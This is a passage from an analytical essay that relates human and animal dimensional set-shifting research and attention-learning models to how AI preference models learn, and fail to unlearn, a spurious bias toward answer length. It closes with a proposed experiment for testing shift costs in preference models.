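The scoring produces part of that effect. Suppose a volunteer keeps following the old building after a hidden change. If the other building is now the target, the volunteer makes two errors before getting any feedback. If a face is the target, the volunteer makes one. With new pictures, following a face or building picked at random produces one error on average. Hidden ID shifts therefore start with an extra error, even for someone who adapts immediately. The old target was also rewarded before the change, so the comparison combines the effect of not seeing the change with the effect of old rewards.

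Young children show a similar pattern on the Dimensional Change Card Sort, where about twice as many three-year-olds switch rules if the cards have new colours and shapes. Sirois and Shultz also think that new stimuli make a shift more obvious, but they found no well-replicated difference in the older literature between shifts with familiar stimuli and shifts with new ones. Perhaps the experiments differed too much in other ways. With familiar stimuli, the old rule is still rewarded some of the time, which can slow a learner, but some old answers also remain correct, which can make the new problem easier.

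The shift cost appears even in total-change designs, so visible change doesn't eliminate it. Novelty may prompt learners to search, but they tend to start with the old dimension.

### Telling people what matters now

An instruction can supply the missing information, as a new prompt can for an AI agent. How much the instruction helps depends on what it specifies. People who took the CANTAB task knew that the rule would change, and many still failed the ED shift. In other experiments, researchers have told people exactly which cues to use.

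These experiments start from the *learned predictiveness effect*. People first see pairs of cues, such as two foods that a patient has eaten. One food in each pair always predicts the same allergic reaction, and the other occurs equally often with two different reactions. The foods then appear in new pairs with new reactions, and both foods in a pair are now equally informative. People still learn more about the food that was informative before. The effect concerns particular cues, so it isn't quite the same as a set for a whole dimension, but it raises the same question of whether people can drop an old preference when asked.

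In 2012, Mitchell, Griffiths and colleagues reported that instructions can reverse a learned bias in attention. They told some people that the previously predictive cues would stop being predictive and that the other cues would become predictive. These people then looked longer at the formerly useless cues and learned more about them. The complete reversal suggested that the original bias came from deliberate reasoning, in which people assume that what mattered before will matter again.

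Shone and Livesey (2013), in *Automatic and Instructed Attention in Learned Predictiveness*, ran a similar experiment with 48 students, who learned about one patient's allergies and then about another's. Half were told the new patient was probably allergic to the same foods, and they showed the usual preference for formerly predictive foods. The other half were told the new patient was probably allergic to different foods, and in this group the preference disappeared but didn't reverse. This could be a compromise between reasoning and an automatic habit of attention. Or the instruction may have been hard to follow, because people may have to recall which foods used to be predictive before they can work out which to attend to.

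Their second experiment removed that difficulty by naming the four foods that affected the new patient, two of which had been predictive before. The 19 students in the analysis learned more about those two than about the other two, although reasoning from the instructions alone should have produced equal learning. Among the foods *not* named, students learned less about the formerly predictive ones, whereas an automatic bias towards old predictors should have made them learn more. Shone and Livesey suggest that experience makes a cue easier both to attend to and to ignore. Alternatively, the old predictor may interfere when people have to ignore it in favour of its partner, so that they learn less about the pair as a whole.

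Cobos, Vadillo and colleagues (2018), in *Learned predictiveness acquired through experience prevails over the influence of conflicting verbal*, looked for an automatic effect in the first moments of attention. Students learned to categorize pairs of coloured shapes, in which one shape predicted the right answer. The researchers then told the students which shapes would matter from that point on. During the task, a small white square appeared on one of the two shapes, and the students pressed a key to show where it was. A faster response suggests that they were already attending to that side.

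When the square appeared a quarter of a second after the shapes, students responded faster if it was on the formerly predictive shape. The instructions had no detectable effect on this difference. They did speed up responses to named shapes that were new, so students had read the instructions and could use them. Instructions also affected how much students learned, but experience had a larger effect. Students learned more about a formerly predictive shape that the instructions had left out than about a formerly useless one that the instructions had named.

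Cobos and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. Attention may go to an old predictor automatically, before knowledge of the instructions affects it. Or the students may have been choosing to prepare their answer to the categorization problem, although the instructions said to deal with the square first. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment that found the same bias when the two tasks were completely separate. There was no bias when the square appeared after a full second, which may be why studies that measure looking over longer periods find that instructions have more influence.

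Some students may have gone back to the old shape because they had forgotten the new advice. At the end, the students remembered the instructions much less clearly for the pair where the instructions contradicted their experience. The content of the instructions explained about 4% of the variation in memory ratings for that pair, compared with 35% for the pair where instructions and experience agreed.

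Instructions may also help create the bias. In *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* (2022), people came to look longer at predictive stimuli only when they were allowed to anticipate the target and respond early. Response timing differed along with the instructions, so either could be responsible. But an attentional habit that forms only when people are trying to predict something is not fully automatic, even if it later resists an instruction to stop.

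## Formal models and neural-network simulations

The experiments show that people and animals have a shift cost, but not what causes it. It might require a dedicated attention mechanism that learns how much each dimension matters, or it might arise in any learner that adjusts its associations after each error. Simulations can help decide between these explanations, because a modeller can remove a mechanism and see whether the shift cost disappears. The answer matters for preference models because they learn by adjusting weights and have no built-in list of dimensions such as length and correctness.

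### Mackintosh's rule

In 1975, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that learners attend more to cues that have predicted outcomes well, and learn faster about the cues they attend to. Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *Attention and associative learning in humans*, write the learning part of the theory as

Δ*V* = *S*α(λ − *V*)

Here *V* is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and *S* is a fixed learning rate. The cue's *associability*, α, is the attention it receives. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which shrinks as the learner comes to expect the outcome.

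Suppose *S* is 0.3, λ is 1 and *V* starts at 0. Each trial then closes a fraction 0.3α of the gap between *V* and λ, so after *n* trials *V* = 1 − (1 − 0.3α)ⁿ. If α stays at 0.9, each trial closes 27% of the gap and *V* reaches 0.8 in about 5 trials, compared with 3% per trial and about 53 trials if α stays at 0.1.

A learner whose attention never changed would therefore pay a very high price for leaving a dimension. In the theory, however, α rises when a cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls when it predicts worse. Mackintosh didn't fully specify how, as Navarro notes in *MAC1975*, a guide to a software version of the model. Le Pelley and colleagues use

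Δα = θ(|λ − *V*ₓ| − |λ − *V*|)

where *V*ₓ is the strength of the other cues and θ controls how fast attention changes. They keep α between 0.1 and 1. If θ is 0.1 and the other cues predict nothing, α rises on each trial by a tenth of the cue's current strength. The table follows a cue that starts with α at 0.1.

| After trial | Strength if α stays at 0.1 | Strength if α changes | α, if it changes |
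|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

With attention updating, the cue reaches 80% on trial 19 instead of trial 53. Updating makes almost no difference at first, because attention can't grow until the learner has learned something about the cue. A cue that starts at 0.9 still needs about 5 trials, so the gap between the two cues shrinks from about 48 trials to 14.

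This example makes learning look easier than it would be if other cues competed. When a rat has to move from odour to digging material, each new scent still accompanies the food half the time. The rat also attends closely to scents, so their strength would soon be around 0.5. If *V*ₓ is 0.5 throughout, attention to the material can't rise until the material's strength passes 0.5. That takes 23 trials, and the material reaches 80% only on trial 41. A useless dimension can therefore slow learning about a useful one just by accompanying the food half the time. These trial counts depend on the chosen rates and aren't estimates for real rats.

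In Mackintosh's model, attention attaches to particular features, such as red, rather than to colour as a whole. Mackintosh suggested that attention spreads between similar features, and that red is more like yellow than like a triangle. This would explain why learners do better when new colours replace the old ones than when shape becomes the relevant dimension. Other models attach attention to the dimension itself. Le Pelley and colleagues point out that the results of the ordinary shift experiment fit both kinds of model.

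They also offer a simpler rule, in which α equals the size of *V* but never falls below 0.1. It accounts for most of the human findings on attention and reward, but in a choice task it gives the relevant dimension no advantage if non-reward counts as zero. After a colour problem, the rewarded colour has a strength of 1 and the other colour 0. Each shape has been rewarded half the time, so both are near 0.5. Attention to the two dimensions is then equal on average, and a new colour would inherit no more of it than a new shape. Mackintosh's comparison avoids this problem because both colours predict what follows them better than the shapes do. The simpler rule could avoid it too if the learner treated "no reward" as an outcome in its own right.

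A model's predictions also depend on whether attention goes to reliable or unreliable predictors. In 1980, Pearce and Hall proposed that attention goes to cues whose consequences are still surprising. Such a learner would keep attending to the irrelevant dimension, which never predicts reliably, and should find an ED shift easier than an ID shift. Le Pelley and colleagues found little support for this principle in people, though there are many reports of it in other animals. The rats with a disrupted cingulate cortex behaved somewhat as the principle predicts, learning an ED shift faster than the ID problems before it.

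### ALCOVE

The best-known model that attaches attention to whole dimensions is ALCOVE, which Kruschke (1991) describes in *Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization*. The model stores every training stimulus. When a new one appears, each stored stimulus becomes active according to how similar it is:

activation = exp(−*c* Σ αᵢ*d*ᵢ)

In this formula, *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two stimuli on dimension *i*, αᵢ is the attention to that dimension, and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The stored stimuli then activate the categories through learned weights. After feedback, the model adjusts the weights and the attention in the direction that reduces the squared error, a method called *gradient descent*.

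Attention here changes how similar two objects are. If a yellow triangle and a yellow diamond differ by one unit of shape and *c* is 2, their similarity is e^(−1.8), or 0.17, when attention to shape is 0.9. When attention to shape is 0.1, their similarity is 0.82, and most of what the model learns about one applies to the other. This helps while colour decides the answer, because both objects need the same one. Once shape decides it, they need different answers, and each correction for the triangle makes the diamond's answer somewhat worse until attention to shape has grown.

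ALCOVE reproduces the human result in the exclusive-or experiment. Kruschke reports that it learns the new rule much more easily when the rule uses a dimension that was relevant before. Two later models, RASHNL and EXIT, change how attention shifts. RASHNL adds a large, rapid shift of attention after each error and then stores only part of that shift for later trials. As of 2009, nobody had checked whether RASHNL still favors formerly relevant dimensions. EXIT can learn to attend differently to different combinations of cues. ALCOVE and RASHNL have only one attention setting for all stimuli, so by themselves they can't represent an attentional set that holds on a red screen but not on a green one.

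Simulations described by Kruschke may explain why a learner would have a mechanism that makes change harder. The networks in these simulations evolved only to make as few errors as possible over a lifetime, and the best ones could quickly shift attention between cues. In the simulated environment, some cues changed less often than others and so served as a context for the rest. The simulations suggest that selective attention can reduce errors overall by speeding up learning, even if it sometimes favors the wrong cues.

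### Does ordinary backpropagation attend?

Engineers usually train networks with *backpropagation*, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly. To test whether this is enough to reproduce human attention, Kruschke (1991) first had 160 people sort eight rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a vertical line inside. A single dimension determined the category for two groups of 40, while the other two groups had a diagonal category boundary, so they needed both height and position.

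People and ALCOVE both learned the single-dimension categories much faster than the others. A backpropagation network with one hidden layer learned all four at essentially the same pace, even though it had five adjustable parameters and ALCOVE had four. The network's predicted choice probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 0.152 against the human data, compared with 0.116 for ALCOVE.

The reason lies in the hidden units between input and output. The weights coming into a hidden unit define the direction along which it measures the stimuli, and backpropagation does not favor the direction "height" over a diagonal that mixes height with position. ALCOVE, by contrast, can stretch or shrink the space only along the dimensions it starts with, and people seem to have a similar limitation.

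*Human Category Learning* (1993) confirmed the failure with fits to new human data and described a second, in which backpropagation networks abruptly lose old associations when they learn new examples. It also showed that a network with the usual kind of hidden unit can approximate ALCOVE, so the difficulty came from the standard arrangement of these units rather than the units themselves.

Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, asked whether deeper networks do better. They trained a network with one hidden layer on Kruschke's rectangles and again found no difference between the two kinds of category. When they added a second hidden layer of three units, the network learned the single-dimension categories faster than the other kind, with no attention mechanism built in. This deeper network learned very slowly overall, however, and they gave it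 2,000 training trials, compared with 50 for the shallower one.

Hanson and colleagues then used pictures of faces, with 2,500 pixels as the input. This time both the shallow and the deep network learned one kind of category faster, as people did. They take this as evidence that even a network with a single hidden layer can show a human-like bias if the stimuli are rich enough. But each of the easier categories contained faces generated from one prototype, while the harder categories mixed faces from two. The average correlation between faces within a category was 0.89 in the easy condition and 0.65 in the hard one, and the two easy categories also differed more from each other than the two hard ones did. Almost any learner would find such categories easier, whether or not it attended selectively. The rectangle results are better evidence, although they come from only ten runs of each network.

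These comparisons measure how fast a network learns its first categories, and none of them includes a shift. A network with no preference for single dimensions might still carry something over from one problem to the next.

### Networks with no attention module

The dispute over shifts began in 1996, when Raijmakers and colleagues trained backpropagation networks on the classic discrimination problems. The networks behaved like young children, and the researchers claimed that networks of this type couldn't simulate the rule-based behavior of adults. Sirois and Shultz (1997), in *A neural network model of discrimination shifts*, argued that using hidden layers had distorted the results. A network can learn that squares are correct, for example, without a hidden layer.

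Their own networks had no hidden units and no attention module. Eight input units represented the shape and colour of the left and right objects, with two units for each feature of each object. The inputs connected directly to two output units, which indicated a choice of left or right. Training continued until every output was within 0.01 of its target for "adult" networks, so that they learned each problem thoroughly, and within 0.4 for "preschool" networks, so that training ended early.

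Sirois and Shultz trained 280 networks of each kind. The table gives the average number of epochs the networks needed after the change. An epoch is one pass through the four pairs of objects.

| Change | Deep training ("adult") | Shallow training ("preschool") |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 6.48 | 4.25 |
| Nonreversal shift | 10.08 | 4.28 |
| ID shift | 8.43 | 2.93 |
| ED shift | 9.69 | 3.59 |

Both the deeply and the shallowly trained networks learned the ID shift reliably faster than the ED shift. The ED shift took 1.26 epochs longer after deep training and 0.66 epochs longer after shallow training, about 15% and 23% more than the ID shift took. Only the deeply trained networks learned reversals faster than nonreversal shifts. Varying only the depth of training therefore reproduced the whole age pattern, which none of the older psychological theories had done. The deep and shallow results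 can't be compared directly, because the deeply trained networks also had to meet a much stricter standard after the shift.

If thorough training is what separates adults from preschoolers, then distracting adults so that they can't rehearse should make them perform like preschoolers. Sirois and Shultz predict, but didn't test, that such adults would find reversal and nonreversal shifts equally easy but would still learn ID shifts faster than ED shifts.

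A network with no attention can carry learning over to shapes it has never seen because of how the input is coded. Each shape is a pattern of −1 and 1 on the same two units, so weights that the network learned for the old shapes also affect its response to the new ones. If every shape and colour had its own input unit, the first problem would leave the weights for all the new ones unchanged, and the two kinds of shift would be equally hard on average. Shape and colour also have separate units, and the network can't combine them because it has no hidden layer. Although Sirois and Shultz left out the attention module, their coding of the stimuli specifies which features belong to the same dimension.

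### Memory and prediction error

*Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (Malloy, Seow and Gonzalez, 2025) compared four simulated learners on the same task. Each learner chose among three options that varied on three dimensions. Choosing the option with one particular feature, such as red, earned a reward 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others earned one 25% of the time. After 50 trials, the high-reward feature changed to another on the same dimension or to one on a different dimension, and the learner had 50 more trials.

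Two of the learners kept a running estimate of each feature's value and updated it using prediction errors. The other two stored every experience and valued an option based on the outcomes of similar past options. Within each pair, one learner weighted all dimensions equally and the other learned the weights.

Of the four learners, only the memory-based one that also learned to weight dimensions did worse just after an ED shift than just after an ID shift. Memory alone did not produce this difference. The learner set its weights by *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose it picks the red option on half its trials and earns a reward on half of all trials. Its uncertainty about the reward is 1 bit before it considers colour. Knowing whether the option was red changes the chance of reward to 75% or 25%, which leaves 0.81 bits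 of uncertainty. Colour therefore provides 0.19 bits of information about the reward, while an irrelevant dimension provides about zero. The learner calculates this over its whole memory, so the earlier trials on which colour predicted reward continue to add to colour's weight after the shift.

The same learner performed best of the four by the end of the ED condition, so the weights that first hurt its performance later improved it. Its performance also dropped more sharply after an ED shift when it was also given the rewards for the options it hadn't chosen, because the extra information had made its weights more accurate for the old problem.

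Malloy and colleagues conclude that measures such as mutual information may describe human attention better than prediction errors do. The simulations don't support a conclusion that broad, because the error-based learner had little chance of showing the effect. Their equation moves the weight of each feature of the chosen option towards the reward just received. If the weights belong to dimensions, they all move together, since every option has a colour and a shape. If they belong to particular features, a reward for choosing red doesn't change the weight of blue. The learner can't come to prefer colour to shape in either case.

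An error-based rule can produce the difficulty of shifting between dimensions if it moves attention towards the dimension that would have predicted better, as in Talwar and colleagues' model of the CANTAB data. Malloy and colleagues collected no human data, and the human pattern they aimed to reproduce comes from a 1966 experiment with children.

### When shared attention collapses

Most of these models use a single attention value for each dimension or cue, whatever the learner is trying to predict. *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail* (Dome, 2026) shows that this can break down when a model learns about several outcomes at once. The model combines the errors for all the outcomes into one adjustment, so each outcome's error affects how much attention a cue gets when predicting any of them.

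Suppose a cue helps to predict one outcome out of five. The error for that outcome would raise attention to the cue by 0.2, and the errors for the other four would each lower it by 0.1, for a total change of −0.2. If attention to the cue was 0.15, it would fall below zero, so the model resets it to zero. The cue loses all its attention even though it was useful for predicting one of the outcomes. Learning can also fail without a reset. If the error for one outcome would raise attention by 0.3 and the error for another would lower it by 0.3, the changes cancel and the model learns nothing about where to attend.

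Dome tested shared attention in three simulations, each with four features and either three or five outcomes. In the first two, attention fell to zero for every feature by the end, including features that belonged to only one stimulus, across the whole range of step sizes. In the third, where the outcomes of different stimuli overlapped, opposing demands produced almost no net change in attention to the shared features. Giving each feature a separate attention value for each outcome solved both problems. The two designs are identical when there is only one outcome.

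The collapse may be less severe in practice. Dome trained the associations first and switched attention on afterwards, whereas EXIT learns associations and attention together and has fitted human data from tasks with several outcomes. Dome doesn't claim that the earlier models are inadequate for the experiments they were built to explain.

The simulations do not include a shift, but they have implications for one. A model whose attention has collapsed no longer favors any dimension, so it has no attentional set to carry into the next problem. A learner with separate attention for each outcome could have a strong set for colour when predicting one outcome and none when predicting another. The difficulty of a shift would then depend on which outcome the learner had to predict in the new problem.

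### A cost without an attention rule

A very small learner is enough to answer the original question. Suppose the strength of an association is the product *av*, where *v* is a weight for one exemplar, such as yellow, and *a* is a weight that all colours share. Ordinary gradient descent at a rate of 0.3 changes the two weights as follows:

- Δ*v* = 0.3*a*(1 − *av*)
- Δ*a* = 0.3*v*(1 − *av*)

This learner doesn't compare predictors and has no component labelled attention. Suppose an earlier colour problem has left the shared weight at 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape. A new exemplar has no history, so its *v* starts at zero. If nothing competes with it, a new colour reaches 80% of full strength in 4 trials and a new shape in 13. The low shared weight slows learning about shape as low associability does in Mackintosh's model, and the weight recovers the same way, slowly at first and then faster.

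A learner will therefore show a shift cost if it has two properties. First, it has a component shared by all exemplars on a dimension, including those it hasn't encountered yet. Second, what it learns through that component survives the shift and makes the same dimension easier to use again. The shared component is the attention weights in ALCOVE, the input units in Sirois and Shultz's networks, and a score calculated from memory in Malloy and colleagues' successful learner. The learners without a shift cost lacked the first property. They assigned values to particular features or treated all dimensions alike, so a new colour had no advantage over a new shape.

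A dedicated attention mechanism can make it harder for a learner to shift to a new dimension, but the difficulty can also arise without one. Gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee it, because the outcome depends on how the learner represents its stimuli. In these simulations the modeller usually decided which features formed a dimension. A network trained on raw input has to learn these groupings, and they may differ from the ones people use.

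We can learn much less from the simulations about the size of the ED disadvantage. After deep training, the disadvantage was 15% in Sirois and Shultz's networks, while the control rats tested by Knott and colleagues needed about 40% more trials for the ED problem than for the ID problem. An epoch in a network isn't equivalent to a rat's trial, and changing a learning rate or starting weight could raise or lower the simulated figure.

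## What the evidence predicts for a preference model

A preference model that scores answers by their length faces something like an ED shift if the better answer becomes the correct one rather than the longer one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) compares networks that rely on shortcuts to animals that solve a task using a cue the experimenter never intended. Set-shifting experiments add evidence about what happens after the cue stops working.

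The inference from animals and people to preference models has four premises:

1. In the training comparisons, a surface dimension such as length predicts which answer wins.
2. The model learns to use length in general, so its scores for answers it has never seen also depend on length.
3. In deployment, length stops predicting quality, and correctness has to decide.
4. A learner that carries over a general readiness to use one dimension learns more slowly when another becomes decisive.

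Developers can check whether a model relies on length and whether length still predicts quality. Premise 4 is less certain, because it holds for people, rats and some simple networks, but not for goldfish in one experiment or for networks that learn about each feature separately. The conclusion therefore depends on which of these learners a preference model resembles.

### A preference model with two features

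Developers usually train preference models with the *Bradley-Terry loss*. If *r* is the score the model gives an answer, the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The loss on one comparison is −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), which is small when the model gave the winner a much higher score.

Suppose a preference model scores each answer as a quality weight times its quality plus a length weight times its length. The two answers in each comparison differ by one unit on both. The better answer always wins, and it is longer in 90% of comparisons and shorter in the other 10%, which are the conflict trials. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer.

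An untrained model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the quality weight by 0.5 and the length weight by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. Length gets 80% as much weight as quality, although quality alone explains every judgment. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identify this early stage as the point where gradient descent picks up a surface correlation. The table gives the weights after ten steps, with each step averaged over all the comparisons.

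| What the model learns from | Quality weight | Length weight | Chance given to the better answer on conflict trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.26 | None | 91% |
| Quality and length together | 1.86 | 1.05 | 69% |
| Length first, then both for ten steps | 1.34 | 1.95 | 35% |

In the last row, the model was first trained on length alone until the length weight settled at ln 9, or about 2.2. The quality weight then rises by only 0.18 on its first step, instead of 0.5, because the model already predicts the right winner in most comparisons and has little error left to learn from. Blocking therefore occurs here without an attention mechanism. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyzes a related effect in neural networks, in which learning a strong feature slows the learning of a weaker one.

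Comparisons in which the better answer is longer raise both weights equally, so only conflict trials, in which the better answer is shorter, can raise the quality weight above the length weight. If the length weight starts at 2.2, the quality weight overtakes it after 16 steps when 10% of comparisons are conflict trials, and after roughly 150 steps when 1% are.

With enough training, length becomes unimportant in this example, but this happens very slowly. For a closely related loss, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of the surface feature relative to quality falls in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. Halving that relative influence can therefore require squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

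A preference model keeps its weight on length permanently if length provides information that the model's estimate of quality lacks. Suppose the quality estimate correctly predicts the preferred answer in 70% of comparisons and length does so in 80%, with independent errors. The loss is then lowest with a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 on quality and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 on length, so the model always scores the longer answer higher. It is right 80% of the time in training, but only 50% once length stops predicting quality. The quality estimate alone would still be right 70% of the time.

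More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a general formula for the weights that a model settles on when the gaps between scores are small. With two features like these, the length weight is proportional to

(μ_L − ρμ_Q)/(1 − ρ²)

Here μ_L is the share of comparisons the longer answer wins minus the share it loses, μ_Q is the same for the answer with the higher estimated quality, and ρ is the correlation between the differences in length and in estimated quality. The length weight is zero only when μ_L equals ρμ_Q, so that length predicts the winner no better than its correlation with estimated quality implies. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues conclude that surface features "generically" receive some weight. This exception matters because it covers any model that estimates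 quality perfectly when the judges care only about quality.

### Five predictions

If the analogy holds, it predicts the following:

1. A preference model with fixed weights does not shift at all, however many errors it makes.
2. When developers retrain the model with new labels, it needs more of them to learn a neglected dimension than to learn a new problem within the dimension it already uses.
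3. Correction may reverse the old dimension, so that the model prefers short answers, or move the model to another surface dimension.
4. The rarer the conflict trials among the new labels, the slower the change.
5. A system that gets feedback and instructions within a session can shift without retraining, but it may perseverate.

Prediction 1 follows from how developers use these models, not from the animal experiments. A deployed preference model with fixed weights gives the same answer the same score every time, so it is as likely to fail on its thousandth conflict trial as on its first, though how often it fails is still unknown.

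Prediction 2 applies the shift cost to labels. Brown and Young (2026) provide some indirect support in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Some agents then learned to find a second object, which might share a feature with the first, such as a red diamond after a red cross. Agents that already valued one feature of the new object came to value its other feature much less than they would have if both had been new.

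Brown and Young's simplified model of the agents suggests why. Suppose colour and shape are equally easy to learn, and training continues until an object's features add up to a target value of 1. After training on the red cross, red and cross are worth 0.5 each. The red diamond then starts at 0.5, and red and diamond split the remaining 0.5, so diamond ends at 0.25. If red had also been new, diamond would have reached 0.5. The result resembles blocking, but it concerns what agents valued at the end of training, not how quickly they learned. Each agent also came from a single training run.

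Prediction 3 follows partly from how training changes the weights. Suppose a model with a length weight of 2.2 and no quality weight trains only on new comparisons in which a shorter, better answer wins. Each step raises the quality weight and lowers the length weight by the same amount. When the model gives the better answers a 90% chance of winning, the length weight has reached zero. If training continues until that chance is 95%, the length weight falls to about −0.4, and the model scores the shorter of two equally good answers higher.

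A test in which the better answer is always shorter would count this reversal as an improvement. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests models on comparisons in which surface features are unrelated to quality. On these, a preference for short answers does as much harm as a preference for long ones. A reversal may also be easy to learn. Human adults usually reverse a choice faster than they switch to a different dimension, and *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) argues that long training aligns a network's internal features with its task, which should help the network adapt if every correct answer flips.

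The model might instead switch to another surface dimension that fits the new labels, such as how confident an answer sounds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which penalizing length during training made a language model's answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

Prediction 4 applies to both the ideal learner and the two-feature model, since each needs conflict trials to tell the dimensions apart. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) reports the same pattern in a toy classifier. For many iterations, the classifier was only as accurate as the surface feature alone would allow, and it took longer to learn when that feature predicted the answer more strongly. Developers who mix a few corrective comparisons into a large old dataset should therefore expect slow change, even if every new label is right.

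Prediction 5 concerns language models, which can use corrections and instructions in the current conversation without any change to their weights. The human experiments suggest that naming the dimension that now matters helps more than saying only that an answer was wrong, and that some of the old preference may survive even a clear instruction. The old preference may also return in the next session, when the correction is no longer in the model's input. Blocking could occur within a session too. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) finds it in linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind most language models, when they update their memory by correcting errors. If a user keeps approving answers that are both long and correct, such a model could attribute the approval to length and learn little about correctness.

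### Objections to the analogy

A preference model that neglects correctness has probably *blocked* it, whereas learners in an ordinary shift experiment have seen that the new dimension was irrelevant. This difference may have little effect on later learning in people, since Uengoer and colleagues found that people learned about blocked and uninformative cues at the same rate.

The difference could matter more for a preference model. People seem to withdraw attention from a blocked cue, but a network may have had too little error to learn from, and the errors return once length stops predicting which answer wins. A two-feature model with a length weight of 2.2 gives a shorter, better answer only a 10% chance of winning, so its first corrective comparison raises the quality weight by 0.9, compared with 0.5 in an untrained model. This model still has to unlearn length, but it isn't slow to learn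 about quality. A real preference model would also be slow to learn about quality only if its earlier training had changed something the two-feature model doesn't have, such as internal features tuned to length at the expense of correctness. The need for this extra change is the most serious problem for prediction 2.

Another objection is that a preference model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it may already represent correctness well and merely give it too little weight. A few labels could then be enough. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes this idea for image classifiers, which may learn the right features but rely too much on misleading ones in their last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that retraining only that layer on separate,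 balanced data can correct a classifier's reliance on backgrounds and textures. But when Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the retrained models were still susceptible to misleading features.

Pretraining may well shorten the delay in learning when the relevant dimension changes, but it needn't remove it. Adults have recognized colours and shapes since childhood, and they still take longer to learn a problem after such a change. So did Birrell and Brown's rats, which had practised with every dimension the day before the test.

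Correctness is also much harder to detect than colour or odour, because a model has to work out whether an answer is right. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that image models sometimes relied on a feature with a simple relationship to the label even when a feature with a more complex relationship predicted it better. Simulations in *PALMS* (2026) suggest that correctness should also be easier to block than a more noticeable dimension. The objection therefore gives further reason to expect models to neglect correctness, but it makes slow correction harder to interpret. A model might need many labels because correctness is difficult to judge, whatever it had learned before. The pigeon experiment had the same problem with colour and orientation, and it shows that the solution is to compare learners that face the same final problem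 after different training.

The people who provide the labels may not be able to tell which answers are correct either. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work of Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, a commenter distinguishes answers that look good at a glance from those that still look good after careful checking. The reply accepts that if developers can observe only the result of careful checking, their correction can't take a model beyond what that checking reveals. A model could then shift completely to rewarding answers that look good after careful checking and still reward mistakes that the checking misses.

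Finally, animals get feedback trial by trial after the change, while a deployed preference model gets none until its developers collect new labels. Predictions 2 to 4 apply only to training on those labels, which also differs from a rat's training in other ways. Developers may reuse the same labels several times, or mix them with old comparisons in which length still predicts the winner. They can also discard the biased model and train a new one from the original language model. The new model has no set for length to abandon, but it can acquire one if the old comparisons are still in the data.

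### A direct test

Searches of the preprint server arXiv turn up no ID/ED test of a preference model. The closest experiment is probably by Malloy and colleagues. Their simulated learners received ready-made features and rewards, whereas a preference model reads answers and learns from comparisons.

Studies of correction usually measure how much bias remains after a fixed amount of training. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced a measure of preference models' bias toward length from 60.1% to 45.2%. The figure for people was 33.7%. These results don't show whether another problem based on length would have been easier to learn.

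Moya, Matlia and colleagues come closer, because they compare models with different training histories. They corrected language models using *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features, with the winner chosen at random. They then tested the models on hotel comparisons in which the surface features favoured the worse hotel. With 2,000 ties, models that started fresh were right 95.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for models that had already learned the bias. With 100 ties, the previously trained models did better, at 67.3% against 55.9%. Earlier biased training can therefore help or hinder, depending on the amount of correction. But both kinds of model also trained on the original biased comparisons during correction, and neither had an ID problem.

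A proper test needs two dimensions, each with many interchangeable exemplars. Correctness can't be one of them, because "correct" and "incorrect" can't be replaced with new exemplars. One solution is to use pairs of answers to arithmetic problems in which each answer contains exactly one mistake. The surface dimension is the layout, such as a bulleted or a numbered list, and the substance dimension is the kind of mistake, such as a rounding error or a missing minus sign. The model has to identify the kind of mistake, much as it has to determine whether an ordinary answer is right.

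The researchers would first train a model on several problems that depend on the same dimension, either layout or type of mistake. In a layout problem, answers with bulleted lists might beat answers with numbered lists, whatever mistakes they contain. In a mistake problem, answers with a rounding error might beat answers with a missing minus sign, whatever their layout. The final problem would use new layouts, such as tables or paragraphs, and new mistakes, such as wrong units or miscopied numbers.

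| Training problems | Final problem | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Mistake | ID |
| Layout | Mistake | ED |
| Layout | Layout | ID |
| Mistake | Layout | ED |
| None | Mistake | No earlier set |
| None | Layout | No earlier set |

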